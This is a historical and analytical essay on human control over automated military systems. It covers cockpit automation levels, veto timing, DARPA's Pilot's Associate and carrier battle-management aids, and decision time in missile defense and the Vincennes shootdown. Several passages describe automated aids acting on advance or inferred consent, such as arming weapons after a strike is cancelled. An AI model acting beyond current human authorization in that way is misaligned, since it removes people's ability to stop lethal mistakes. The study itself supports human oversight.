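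Requiring approval for each shot doesn't fully remove the problem, because even a single shot starts an automated process. After the pilot presses the button, a computer may choose the moment of release, and the missile then steers itself. The important questions are how many targets the consent covers and how much can change before the weapon hits. If a pilot has just identified an aircraft and his missile takes ten seconds to reach it, very little can change. If consent covers an hour's patrol, an airliner could stray into the area or the two sides could agree to a ceasefire in that time.

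Advance permission to fire is easier to justify for some targets than for others. Few harmless objects fly straight at a ship at the speed of a missile, so a Phalanx crew can largely decide in advance whether to fire at one that does. But the intent of an unknown aircraft 50 miles away depends on facts that don't yet exist when advance permission is given, so the crew can't judge it then.

The requirement that consent be "informed" is also hard to meet. Several of McDaniel's other rules help define it. The pilot must be able to find out the status of any function, and the system must mark information whose accuracy is uncertain. Marking works if the system can detect when its information is uncertain. If it misidentifies an aircraft from data that look good, the display shows no mark, and the pilot consents on the basis of a wrong identification.

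A pilot who gives permission in advance also has to remember that he gave it. McDaniel described the crash of a B-1A bomber whose pilot forgot that someone had switched the automatic fuel transfer to manual. When the wings moved forward, the center of gravity was too far back and the aircraft stalled. One crew member died. A pilot who forgot that automatic firing was on would make the opposite mistake, thinking a function was off when it was on, and would endanger other people. McDaniel proposed giving pilots a way to keep track of which functions they controlled and which the aircraft controlled.

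### When the pilot does not answer

Under McDaniel's sixth rule, an automatic function may take over from an incapacitated pilot only after the system has queried him and he has failed to respond. This is sensible for flying the aircraft. Hard turns can make a fighter pilot black out, and a system that levels the wings when he doesn't respond could save his life.

Silence is poor evidence that the pilot is incapacitated. He may be unconscious, but he may also be busy, his radio may have failed, or he may have decided to ignore the machine. McDaniel didn't specify how long the system should wait or how many times it should prompt the pilot. In practice the machine decides whether the pilot is fit to be in charge, which is hard to reconcile with McDaniel's view that the pilot is always in charge. If the computer decides when control changes hands, the person is no longer the final authority.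 Inagaki considered who makes that decision one of the most crucial questions about systems that shift work between people and computers.

Inagaki still saw a case for letting the computer act on its own. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its pilots had responded at once to a terrain warning by applying full thrust, but they left the speed brake extended from their descent. Inagaki thought a machine that retracted the brake automatically could have prevented the crash. A pilot is very unlikely to want full thrust and the speed brake together, so the machine would have been acting on the pilots' latest intention without asking them.

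Firing a weapon differs from retracting a speed brake because it can't be undone and because nobody can infer from a pilot's silence that he wants to kill someone. McDaniel's third rule seems to forbid a machine to start firing because the pilot has passed out, since an unconscious man can't give informed consent. The rule is less clear about a pilot who switched on automatic firing before he passed out. The machine must hold its fire if each shot needs his approval, but if his earlier consent still counts, it may go on firing with nobody able to stop it.

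Two further rules cover the return of control to the pilot. After an override or a failure, the function must stay in a "safe or neutral state" until he has taken control. That might mean steady flight for an autopilot and presumably means holding fire for a gun, but holding fire is not safe for the pilot or anyone nearby if a missile is approaching.

### A five-second veto

A veto gives the operator real control only if he can notice the warning, understand it, check anything doubtful and press the button before the delay runs out.

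McDaniel estimated that a pilot who watches an automated function continuously can intervene in about one second. A pilot attending to something else needs several seconds to detect the problem, work out what it is, refresh his awareness of the situation and decide what to do. McDaniel cited no experiment for these figures, and he was writing about malfunctions that endanger the aircraft. Recognizing that an autopilot has failed is usually easier than recognizing that a target is the wrong one, so one second is closer to the minimum time for stopping a mistaken attack than to the typical time.

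In the hypothetical example below, a machine announces that it will fire in five seconds at a target that is in fact friendly. All the numbers except McDaniel's one second are invented.

| Pilot | Notice and react | Regain awareness | Check the target | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching, and the display plainly shows the error | 1 s | 0 s | 0 s | 1 s | Stops the shot with 4 s left |
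| Watching, but must consult a second display | 1 s | 0 s | 3 s | 4 s | Stops the shot with 1 s left |
| Watching, but must ask someone by radio | 1 s | 0 s | 15 s | 16 s | 11 s too late |
| Busy, and the display plainly shows the error | 2 s | 4 s | 0 s | 6 s | 1 s too late |

All four pilots have the same authority and the same button, but the veto is real for the two who are already watching and can settle their doubts within four seconds. The busy pilot would have decided in time if he had needed only four seconds in all, so his veto depends on what else he is doing. The pilot with the radio could press the button first and ask afterward, which is prudent if he is unsure and nothing is attacking him. In combat, holding fire may get him killed, and he has to choose before he knows the answer.

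Two of McDaniel's rules would help. The system must display the time remaining, and if the function is critical, a single control action must override it. These rules save time finding and pressing the right button, but they do little for a pilot who doesn't yet understand the situation. A longer delay would help more, and twenty seconds would be enough for all four pilots if the enemy allowed that much time.

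The pilot could also watch the machine the whole time. McDaniel wrote that when a malfunction could destroy the aircraft within a few seconds, a pilot dares not do a less critical task instead of monitoring the automation, so the automation doesn't free his attention. This is a serious problem for Cooper's argument that machines would free commanders for larger questions. A person who uses the freed attention elsewhere is in the same position as the busy pilot in the table. When the delay is short, designers can offer him a real veto or a lighter workload, but they can't count on giving him both.

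People are also poor at monitoring automated systems. McDaniel described an L-1011 airliner that descended on autopilot into a Florida swamp in 1972 while its crew dealt with a faulty warning light, even though instruments and alarms showed what was happening. Any of the three people in the cockpit could have watched the altitude, but the pilot of a single-seat fighter has no one to share that task with.

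Airliners later acquired a collision warning system that also works on a five-second scale. As Inagaki described it, the system issues an instruction, such as to climb, and the pilots are supposed to begin the maneuver within five seconds. They may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong, which it occasionally is. The system can't move the aircraft, so the maneuver doesn't happen unless they act. If it could, and the pilots had five seconds to object, they would be under similar time pressure, but a distracted crew would let a wrong instruction go ahead rather than fail to follow a correct one.

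### Where the options came from

A level on one of these scales describes how the person and the machine interact at a certain point, not how much the person depends on the machine. McDaniel, for example, put the Space Shuttle's flight control computers at level 1 because they only amplify the pilot's commands. But the Shuttle was so unstable that nobody could fly it without them, and NASA installed four such computers and a backup. He put an ordinary autopilot, which a pilot can switch off without much trouble, at level 8.

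McDaniel's levels aren't strictly ordered by what the machine may do without a response from the pilot, either. At level 3, the machine keeps running unless the pilot interrupts it, whereas at levels 4, 5 and 6 it stops and waits for him. A buyer who demanded a weapon "no higher than level 6" would therefore be allowing a level 3 weapon, which continues by default.

The most important omission is where the options come from. McDaniel imagined a machine that shows the pilot a list of five choices. Artificial intelligence aboard the aircraft might have computed them in flight, the designer might have stored them in the program, or the pilot might have typed them in before takeoff. McDaniel wrote that all three cases are level 5, because in each the machine shows a list and waits.

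McDaniel's scale does not account for where the pilot's list of choices came from, and for his purpose that was right. A cockpit designer needs to know when the machine will stop, what the pilot must do next, and how to keep those things consistent from one function to another, whatever the source of the list. But the critics of Strategic Computing cared about the source. A pilot who typed in his own five choices on the ground has done most of the judging himself, with time to think. If a computer worked them out in flight from its own estimate of what the enemy intends, the pilot is choosing among conclusions he had no part in reaching, which is what the critics objected to.

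The same goes for DARPA's system for the carrier group. The commander would have chosen from its list, so the system belongs at about level 2 or level 5. Those levels are modest, and a defender of the system could have cited them truthfully without answering the critics.

Other schemes do somewhat better. *Automation in the Cockpit* (1984) sorted systems by whether the pilot, the computer or both did the work, and by whether the work served a whole mission, a function or a single task. Its design philosophy called for the pilot and the computer to contribute jointly to the mission's goals. Inagaki described a later scheme that divides the work into acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and gives each part its own level of automation. With that scheme, an assessor could record that a person fires the weapon while a machine does nearly all the analysis.

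Inagaki also separated decisions about what is going on from decisions about what to do. An expert system that shows several explanations of the evidence, with its degree of belief in each, is at level 2 or 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. One that shows only the most likely explanation is at level 4. The distinction is useful because seeing "attacker, 60 percent; lost airliner, 30 percent" gives an officer a reason to pick up the radio that seeing only "attacker" doesn't. But the machine still produces all the explanations, and the true one may not be among them.

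Aircrew made a similar distinction about their own role. *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995) contains the proceedings of a 1994 workshop in Cambridge, England, on intelligent assistants for the cockpit. The Royal Air Force officer who opened the workshop treated why aircrew must be in command as the easy question. The aircrew there were willing to have an electronic crew member as long as it never surprised them and they were always in charge. But they also wanted information relevant to their own decision criteria, and they did not want to become "tag along button pushers". A button pusher has complete authority at McDaniel's level 6, because nothing happens until he gives the "GO".

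## Where advice becomes action in the cockpit and the command post

DARPA presented both the Pilot's Associate and the carrier group's battle management system as aids. They are a fair test of the critics' first premise, that the plans gave machines steps that belonged to human judgment. An aid can take over judgment by acting without asking, or by settling so much in advance that the person's choice adds little. The cockpit system came closer to the first, and the command system came closer to the second.

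### One missile radar and five programs

DARPA's plan described the Pilot's Associate only loosely. According to Roland and Shiman, studies that DARPA commissioned afterward gave it its basic form of five cooperating expert systems. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes these as two assessors, two planners and an interface to the pilot. One assessor tracks the aircraft's condition and the other tracks the situation around it. One planner handles the overall mission and the other handles tactics.

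An invented example shows how the work might divide. A pilot is flying low toward a bridge he has orders to bomb when a radar behind a ridge begins to track him. He can drop chaff, strips of metal foil that confuse radar.

| Program | What it works out | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Situation assessment | The signal matches a radar that guides missiles, and the aircraft will be in range in 20 seconds | The type of threat, its position and the time left |
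| System status | One of the two chaff dispensers has jammed, and fuel is slightly below plan | What the aircraft can still do |
| Tactics planner | The pilot could turn behind the ridge, drop chaff or attack the radar | A recommended turn, with chaff from the working dispenser |
| Mission planner | The turn costs two minutes, but he can still reach the bridge and get home | A revised route |
| Pilot interface | The warning is urgent and the fuel can wait | A spoken warning, and the turn drawn on a map |

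The signal may also have resembled a friendly unit's radar, and the tactics planner may have come close to recommending an attack, but the pilot won't know either unless the interface reports it. By the time he hears the warning, the programs have detected the radar, identified it, classified it as hostile and chosen a response, which are the first four of the seven steps to a shot.

The pilot's next step depends on the permissions he has given. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) reviews twenty-five years of such systems and describes several arrangements. The associate could recommend an action for the pilot to take himself, ask him to authorize it, or act on permission he gave before the flight. If this pilot has given permission for chaff but not for steering, and he does nothing, the aircraft will drop chaff but keep flying straight toward the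 missile.

### What a pilot could prearrange

DARPA wrote that the Associate would complement the pilot and not replace him, but also that even the simplest version would perform routine tasks and, "when prearranged", start actions on its own. These statements are compatible because prearranging an action means permitting it in advance. In DARPA's example, a pilot tells the Associate to adjust the controls to his preferred sensitivity if enemy fire damages a wing. The pilot has chosen the setting, sensors can detect the damage, and he would probably welcome the help while struggling to fly a damaged aircraft.

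It is much less clear whether he could give the same kind of permission for a weapon. DARPA's description of the Pilot's Associate doesn't mention weapon release, and the contract probably didn't settle this either. Roland and Shiman quote an Air Force scientist who recalled that the statement of work became "almost philosophical" and did not specify functions and performance. He thought this gave the researchers useful freedom. Without those specifications, the division of authority between pilot and machine would have emerged as the contractors built prototypes, with advice from a task force of experienced flight crews.

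In their review, Miller and Dorneich wrote that the name "associate" was chosen deliberately, over words such as "assistant" and "drone", for a machine with some authority to start its own activities or even interrupt the pilot's. They also wrote that associate systems could act on communications, sensors, flight controls and "even weapons subsystems" if the operator permitted it. Pilots usually gave permission on the ground, either for specific behaviors or for a general level of autonomy.

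So these systems did more than advise. But acting on a weapons subsystem can mean selecting a missile, warming it up or feeding it target data, all of which leave the firing to the pilot. Miller and Dorneich were describing a family of more than 15 major programs in at least five countries, and did not say which of them acted on weapons. Their account makes it plausible that pilots could let DARPA's Associate prepare a weapon, but doesn't show that anyone let it fire one.

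A British system gives a clearer picture of where designers drew the line. The Mission Management Aid was a joint project of British companies and a defense research establishment that began in 1988. J. M. Davies of British Aerospace described it in a paper in the workshop proceedings that Taylor and Reising edited. Nine aircrew took part in the final assessment of the system, which used a simulated attack on a power station in Germany's Harz mountains. The machine handled these events in different ways:

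- When the attack had to be three minutes later than planned, it offered to fly a circle to lose the time.
- When the terrain navigation system degraded, it suggested flying higher, and the pilot accepted.
- When the aircraft crossed into hostile territory, it switched the transponder that identifies friendly aircraft to standby automatically.
- When the aircraft neared the start of its attack run, it armed the weapons automatically.
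- When a missile battery locked on and there was no time to change course, it dropped chaff and flares automatically.

The machine needs the crew's approval to change height but not to arm the weapons, probably because the crew had planned in advance where the attack run would begin, whereas the delay and the navigation fault were surprises. The designers could treat the plan as permission, which works as long as the plan still holds. If headquarters calls off the strike a minute before the run begins, and the pilot is busy with the radio, a machine that follows the plan arms the weapons anyway. Arming a weapon doesn't release it, so this alone kills nobody, but the crew has lost one chance to notice a mistake.

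The designers of a German system, CAMA, promised more restraint, saying it would not intervene in weapons systems without the pilot's orders. But they built it for military transport aircraft, where that limit makes little difference.

### Guessing what the pilot wants

An associate also has to work out what the pilot is trying to do, or it will offer the wrong help. According to Miller and Dorneich, the Pilot's Associate and its Army successor, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, did this mainly by logical deduction from the mission plan and from what the aircraft could do. If the pilot turns away from his route while a missile radar is tracking him, for instance, the program might conclude that he is evading it and display escape routes. If he makes the same turn close to his target, it might conclude that he is lining up an attack.

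CASSY is a German assistant for ordinary instrument flight. Its developers described it in the proceedings that Taylor and Reising edited. It uses the flight plan and a model of normal pilot behavior to calculate what the crew should be doing, then compares this with what the aircraft is doing. If the difference is too large, it checks a stored list of reasons why a crew might leave the plan on purpose, such as avoiding a thunderstorm. If it finds a match, it revises the plan to fit. Otherwise, it treats the deviation as an error and warns the crew.

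CASSY flew for eleven hours between German airports in June 1994, and its developers reported that wrong warnings were infrequent and did no harm. But airline procedures make a crew's intentions unusually easy to guess, and a fighter pilot has good reasons to depart from procedure. The Royal Air Force officer who opened the workshop thought the human ability to surprise an enemy was a great strength, and a computer might classify a surprising move as illogical. A program that infers intent from the plan is therefore likely to do worst when the pilot departs from the plan to surprise an enemy, which is when he is most needed.

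A wrong guess that changes only the display may distract the pilot or hide something useful. The error matters more when a permission depends on the guess. Suppose a pilot has told his associate program to select and arm a weapon whenever he begins an attack. He turns toward the target just for a better look, but the program infers an attack and arms the weapon. The pilot gave the permission, but the program's mistaken inference put it into effect.

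The designers of the Army's helicopter system dealt with part of this problem by letting the pilot tell the system in flight, in effect, that he didn't intend to attack and that it should stop trying to help him do so. The pilot knows his own intent, but he still has to notice when the system has inferred it wrongly and spare the attention to correct it.

The guess also affects what the pilot can know. *The Pilot's Associate*, a 1987 engineering paper, described the system as helping with information management as well as aircraft control. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* reported that the Army's version generated cockpit displays to suit the task at hand. This saves a pilot who is short of time from searching through irrelevant pages, but the program's selection determines which pages are treated as irrelevant.

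Miller and Dorneich thought this could become a legal matter. They wrote that the laws of war require a human to make the final decision to authorize force, and that automation may conflict with that requirement if it takes the authority away or minimizes the person's control over the information needed to exercise it. Critics of Strategic Computing had made a similar argument twenty years earlier, and Miller had spent 17 years working on associate systems. The two reviewers offered this as opinion and cited no case of a pilot misled in this way.

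They also described a restraint that the critics had not considered, which was the pilots' own reluctance. Designers left pilots in charge partly from a sense of moral obligation and partly because pilots were often unwilling to use an associate in realistic settings unless they could control it or at least override it. Most programs "wrestled with conservative, mistrusting and risk-adverse pilots". That reluctance makes it less likely that designers of the Pilot's Associate could have slipped automatic weapon release past the people who would fly with it. Both contractors' teams had completed a full mission in simulation by 1991, so the permissions that pilots gave in those tests put no real target at risk.

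### Who executes the preferred option

For battle management, DARPA's plan contains two descriptions that do not quite agree. The general one sets out a sequence:

1. Alert the decision maker to a developing problem.
2. Generate possible responses.
3. Evaluate them, given uncertain outcomes and conflicting goals.
4. Execute the preferred option.
5. Monitor the results and repeat the process as needed.

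DARPA wrote that the system "must" do all of this, including the execution, and did not say whose preference counted. Read literally, the wording would allow the machine to rate the options, treat the highest-rated one as preferred, and carry it out. But in the carrier group example, the machine waits for the commander to select an option.

The carrier example probably shows more clearly what DARPA meant. Even in the general description, the system alerts a separate "decision maker", who would have little to do if the machine also made the choice. For a command staff, executing an option mostly means drafting orders and checking that people have followed them, which a machine can do without firing a weapon. The loose wording still matters because DARPA expected the same hardware and software to support other uses, including missile defense, where a commander might not have time to choose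 an option.

DARPA's wording supports the modest version of premise 1, which holds even if the commander always makes the selection. DARPA regarded option generation, uncertainty assessment and "multi-attribute value reconciliation" as thinking, since it listed them as "cognitive processes". Multi-attribute value reconciliation means weighing an option's different merits against one another, such as safety against damage to the enemy. DARPA spoke of aiding these processes, but its sequence shows that it wanted a machine to perform them.

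### How one weight reverses a ranking

An invented example shows how much can depend on the evaluation. Warships whose intentions are unclear are approaching a carrier group, and the system offers the admiral three options. It scores each option from 0 to 10 on three criteria that DARPA named: protecting his own forces, damaging the enemy, and the rules of engagement. A 10 on the last criterion means that the option fits the rules comfortably. The system then multiplies each score by a weight, which is 3 for protection and 2 for damage, and adds the results. The last two columns show the totals if the rules of engagement have a weight of 1 or 3.

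| Option | Protection | Damage | Rules | Total, rules × 1 | Total, rules × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | 7 | 9 | 2 | 41 | 45 |
| Approach and challenge them | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 48 |
| Withdraw and watch | 6 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

An immediate strike ranks first and withdrawal last when the weight is 1, but a weight of 3 reverses the order. The ships, weapons and scores are the same in both cases, and the only difference is someone's opinion of how much the rules should count.

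The admiral can choose any of the three options, however they are ranked. But if the screen lists "strike at once" first, he needs a reason to choose another, and he may not know that the order depends on a number that a programmer or staff officer typed in months ago. DARPA named the criteria for the carrier system but did not say who would set their weights.

The ranking may also be more fragile than it looks. A strike ranks first when the weight on the rules is below 2.25, challenging the ships ranks first between 2.25 and 2.5, and withdrawal ranks first above 2.5. At a weight of 2, the totals would be 43, 42 and 40, a near tie that a plain ranked list would not show. A better display would show the admiral how far each weight could move before the order changed.

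Adding up points is also a doubtful way to handle rules of engagement. If the rules forbid a strike, the admiral must not order it, however much damage it would do. But in this scheme, a strike that scored 0 on the rules would total 39 at the lower weight and rank first. The designers could prevent this by removing forbidden options before scoring. DARPA listed the rules alongside protection and damage as inputs for the machine, and did not specify whether they were a limit or another factor to trade against the others.

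The scores also depend on assumptions about the enemy. The strike earns its 7 for protection only if the ships mean to attack. If they don't, a strike could start a battle that nobody else wanted, and the score might fall to 2. That would cut the strike's total at the lower weight from 41 to 26 and put it last. The machine's estimate of the enemy's intent can therefore determine the ranking before anyone argues about weights, so an admiral who wants to check the ranking has to check that estimate too.

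Weighted scores can still be useful, but they become a problem when an admiral sees only the totals. If he sets the weights himself, in port and with time to argue about them, he may think harder about the rules of engagement than he otherwise would.

### What the Navy's prototypes did

The Navy tried out two sets of programs, one aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson* and one at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii. Roland and Shiman describe the carrier's set, the Combat Action Team, as continuing a project that Carnegie Mellon University began in the 1970s. The university planned a system to monitor threats to a carrier group and recommend ways to counter them. One part, the Force Level Alerting System, would recognize and announce possible threats. Another would interview experienced officers and turn their answers into new rules.

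This was the prototype closest to a lethal decision, because its recommendations would concern an enemy who might be about to attack. These were the designers' intentions, and they don't show how officers used the system at sea.

The headquarters project divided a staff's work among five expert systems:

| System | Task |
|---|---|
| FRESH | Monitor the readiness of the fleet and help allocate ships |
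| CASES | Compare the strength of American and hostile forces |
| CAMPSIM | Simulate the outcomes of different courses of action |
| OPGEN | Draw up operation plans that follow a given strategy |
| STRATUS | Help develop strategy for the whole theater |

Together they would have covered most of DARPA's sequence, from noticing a problem to writing the plan. The Navy, not DARPA, set the requirements. It put the test bed in a room near the operational headquarters and fed it the same data the headquarters received, but isolated the test bed so that it couldn't accidentally affect real operations.

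The best account of one of these systems in use comes from a naval supply officer's master's thesis. *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)* (Sherwood, 1988) examines what the Navy would have to change before the Atlantic Fleet could use FRESH too. The system's main operational use at the time was producing a daily list of ships with poor combat readiness for staff meetings. When a ship reported a deficiency, FRESH compared its rating with a threshold the staff had set and issued an alert if the ship fell short. It could then propose replacements. Work that had taken several hours by hand took minutes. Sherwood thought FRESH was at its best when officers asked hypothetical questions, such as what would happen to a battle group if its Aegis cruiser couldn't sail.

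The test bed was isolated, so it could not send orders to ships, but the staff saw its list every day. That is how a decision aid should work, and it means the quality of the output mattered even though the machine controlled nothing.

The output had serious gaps. An alert showed the staff that something was wrong with a ship but not what, so a major equipment failure looked the same as missing training until someone investigated. The database also listed every ship in a class with the same equipment as the first, so all *Spruance*-class destroyers had the equipment of the USS *Spruance*. The Navy's own parts center believed that within five years of the start of a class, later ships shared at most half of the lead ship's equipment. An officer looking for a replacement ship with certain equipment could therefore have received the name of one that didn't have it.

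The thresholds worked much like the admiral's weights, but they could matter more because they could remove an option from the list instead of only moving it up or down. If an officer asked for a replacement with very strong air defenses, FRESH would leave out ships that fell below that level, including one that might have been adequate and much closer. But the officer had set the threshold himself and could change it before any run.

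FRESH is weak evidence for premise 1, because it scheduled ships and nobody fired a weapon on its advice. Sherwood warned that sending the wrong forces could put lives at risk, and choosing which ships go to a crisis does take judgment. But the staff already had rules for that choice, set the thresholds themselves, and had time to make inquiries when an alert puzzled them. The critics' premise fits DARPA's plan for the carrier group much better than what FRESH did in Hawaii.

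### Staff officers and written rules

Staff officers also filter an admiral's options, and a defender of the command systems could add that a written rule is easier to check than a person's judgment. An officer may drop an option because of a hunch, a recent embarrassment or his idea of what the admiral likes to hear, and nobody can look up those reasons afterward. Anyone with access to an expert system's rules can read and dispute them.

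This reply is strong, and the ship data in FRESH support it. A human planner could assume for years that all destroyers of a class carry the same equipment, and his colleagues might never find out. Because FRESH held the assumption in a database, Sherwood could identify it, say how wrong it was likely to be and suggest a better source. The lack of explanations in the alerts was also a visible defect, and the headquarters staff was working to correct it.

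Reading the rules gets harder as the system grows. DARPA estimated that the demonstration system for the carrier group would need about 20,000 rules. An officer who read one rule a minute would need more than eight 40-hour weeks to read them all, and would still have to work out how they affect one another. The contractors' representatives told Sherwood that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to test even one module of FRESH fully, because users could ask it a practically unlimited number of questions. When an answer was wrong, it was hard to tell whether the program or the data had caused the error.

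DARPA also wanted the carrier system to modify itself after each phase of an engagement, based on the results. This would help it learn an enemy's tactics and would address the complaint that such programs are rigid. But it would lose much of the advantage of written rules, which is that a staff can check them before a battle. After the first clash, the staff would be relying on some rules that no one had read. DARPA planned something similar for pilots, whose Associates would automatically exchange certain kinds of newly learned knowledge. False lessons would then spread through a squadron as quickly as useful ones, whereas a staff officer's bad hunch usually stays with his own staff.

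Reading a program's rules also won't reveal the ones nobody wrote. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, researchers in aviation and cognitive engineering, warned that a problem-solving program's knowledge is likely to be incomplete for any complex real-world task. They reported a proposed remedy: designing "cooperative" systems that work on a problem with a person, instead of automated ones that solve it alone. This helps only if the person knows the work well enough to notice what is missing. A commander who replaced his planners with the machine would lose the people best able to find its gaps, but keeping them would save less labor than DARPA hoped.

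Explanations partly make up for this. DARPA wanted the carrier system to explain its ranking of the enemy's possible intentions, the likely outcome of each course of action and its evaluation of them. Sherwood was sure that no senior naval officer would accept a computer's recommendation without seeing how it had been reached. An admiral who asked why a strike came first might learn that it had scored 9 for damage and 2 for the rules of engagement, but he would have to ask whoever had set the weight why the rules counted for so little.

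## Shrinking time to decide

The critics' second premise is that faster war leaves people too little time to review a machine's output. By their reasoning, an admiral who wonders why his screen ranks a strike first won't have the few minutes he needs to find the person who set the weights.

### The race for speed

The argument behind the premise describes a spiral in which faster weapons leave a defender less time to respond, the defender adds computers to keep up, and the opponent builds weapons fast enough to beat the computers, which shortens the time again. DARPA accepted the first half of this argument. Its plan stated that weapons with more speed and range had made battles unfold faster, and that computers had multiplied at every level of command as a result. Critics made the second half of the argument. In *Star Wars*, Rycroft (1985) argued that a defense against nuclear missiles would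 depend on computers because it would have to be extremely fast to match the missiles, and that building it would accelerate trends that already made accidental war more likely.

DARPA, by contrast, reasoned that if a machine collected and sorted the information in seconds, the officer could spend the remaining minutes thinking. It also thought that existing computers wasted time by presenting information inefficiently. It doubted that the operator of an aircraft, tank or ship could take in the information and act on it in time, "even if it were available within the machine".

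### A time budget

Both arguments can be right, and a simple sum shows when:

time to decide = warning time − (sensing + processing + communication + weapon flight)

Warning time runs from when a threat becomes detectable to the last moment when stopping it still helps. Sensing is finding and tracking the threat, and processing is working out what it probably is and what the defender could do. Communication is getting that result to the person who decides and the order back to the weapon. Weapon flight is the time the defending missile needs to reach its target.

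In this example a ship faces an incoming aircraft. All the numbers are invented, and all are in seconds.

| | Old threat, no aid | Old threat, with aid | Faster threat, with aid | Faster threat, no aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Sensing | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Processing | 60 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Communication | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Weapon flight | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
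| Left for the person | 120 | 220 | 70 | −30 |

The aid gives the officer 100 extra seconds against the old threat, as DARPA hoped. When the opponent fields a faster weapon, the officer has only 70 seconds, which is less than he had before getting the aid. The aid saves 100 seconds in both cases, so he ends up worse off once the warning time falls by more than that.

The last column shows why a navy can't leave the race by switching off its decision aid. Without the aid, its officer would be half a minute short of the time needed to decide after the threat appeared. Both sides would have to slow down to recover the original 120 seconds, which is why Smith looked to treaties.

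The sum also leaves out the need to divide attention. An officer with 220 seconds and three unknown aircraft has about 73 seconds for each. If his superiors respond to the new equipment by giving him a larger area to watch, he can lose all the time the aid saved, even if the opponent changes nothing.

### While the engines burn

Missile defense leaves the least time to decide. DARPA expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems for it because the defense would have to react so quickly. In the next sentence, it wrote that the factors affecting decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. DARPA thus expected people to have the smallest part in the kind of situation that the critics thought machines handled worst.

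President Reagan called for such a defense in March 1983, and a team of more than 50 scientists and engineers studied how to build one. The Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984) summarizes their findings. The team divided a missile's flight into four phases. In the first, the boost phase, the engines burn and are easy to see. In the second, the missile releases its warheads and decoys. These coast through space in the third phase and fall back through the atmosphere in the fourth.

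The boost phase is the most valuable time to shoot at a missile. A future missile might carry tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, so destroying it before it releases them could spare later defenses a hundred or more targets. But the engines of a large intercontinental missile of the period burned for only about three to five minutes, and the team named "relatively short engagement times" as a limit on any boost-phase defense.

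The largest attack the team considered was a simultaneous launch of more than 3,000 missiles. If their engines burned for five minutes and the defense could use all of that time, it would have to destroy ten missiles a second. An officer who approved one shot every second could approve shots at only a tenth of the missiles, so nobody could approve each shot individually. A person could at most authorize the shots in advance by switching the defense on, and even that decision would use up part of the five minutes.

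Waiting for the president's approval would let more warheads through. The team gave the example of a defense with three layers, each of which misses 10 percent of its targets, so that 0.1 percent, or 30 out of 30,000 warheads, get past all three. If the first layer sits idle while someone looks for the president, 300 get past the other two. The real number would probably be higher, because those two layers would also have to sort through all the decoys that the first layer failed to prevent.

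The team listed warning of an attack and "initiation of the engagement" as one function. Its description of that function covers surveillance, likely targets and data transfer, but does not mention any person. This is weak evidence that anyone had decided to exclude the president, because a technical summary could easily leave out the question of authority. In April 1984, senators questioned Cooper and Keyworth about this phase, but neither man was announcing a policy.

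A defender could add that a mistaken shot at a missile does far less damage than a mistaken nuclear attack. The team was considering lasers, particle beams and nonnuclear projectiles. Such a weapon would hit nothing if it fired at a radar echo from the moon, though firing at a real rocket on a peaceful mission would be more serious in a crisis. The question stayed theoretical because, as Jacky notes, nobody built the system.

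### Launch on warning

A country that launches on warning fires its own nuclear missiles when it has evidence of an attack, before the enemy's warheads can destroy them on the ground. A person can still make this decision but may have very little time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. If detecting and confirming the attack takes five minutes, reaching the president takes another five, and sending the order and launching the missiles takes eight, the president has about 12 minutes to decide. If the attack comes from a submarine whose missiles arrive in 15 minutes, he has no time to decide, because the other steps take 18.

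Those figures are illustrative, but Rycroft gave a real example of why the minutes matter, taken from Alan Borning's paper on computer reliability and nuclear war. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American commanders in Europe faced four reports at once: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. A general reportedly feared that together they might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a single massive nuclear attack. All four reports were mistaken or had innocent explanations. Each made the others look worse, and a computer that combined them faster would have produced an alarming picture sooner. Only someone with time to check each report separately could have found that the picture was wrong.

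### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a US Navy cruiser with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on its way from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. Aegis has an automatic mode that can launch missiles without approval, but that morning the captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key himself.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry and, in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), reconstructed the episode from the ship's data tapes and the crews' testimony. Iran and Iraq were at war and were attacking shipping in the Persian Gulf, where American warships escorted tankers. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit one of those warships, the USS *Stark*, by mistake. Afterward the Navy told its commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Iran had recently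 moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the Fourth of July.

When the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, the *Vincennes* was already in a gun battle with Iranian small boats.

| Local time | What the ship's tapes show | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending a civilian identification code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
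| 10:20 | 34 miles away at 6,160 feet, still sending only the civilian code | The identification supervisor reports a military code that Iranian F-14s used |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship informs its superiors that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. They agree, but order a warning first |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds his fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, then 14, climbing from 11,230 to 12,000 feet | An operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
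| 10:24 | 10 miles and 12,950 feet at launch, 8 miles and 13,500 feet at impact | Rogers turns the key |

Seven minutes and 8 seconds passed between the first radar contact and the missile's impact. Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds of that between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The rest went to detecting and labeling the aircraft before he knew about it, and to launching the missiles after he had decided. General George Crist, who headed the American command for the region and endorsed the report, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, once the aircraft had come within about ten miles.

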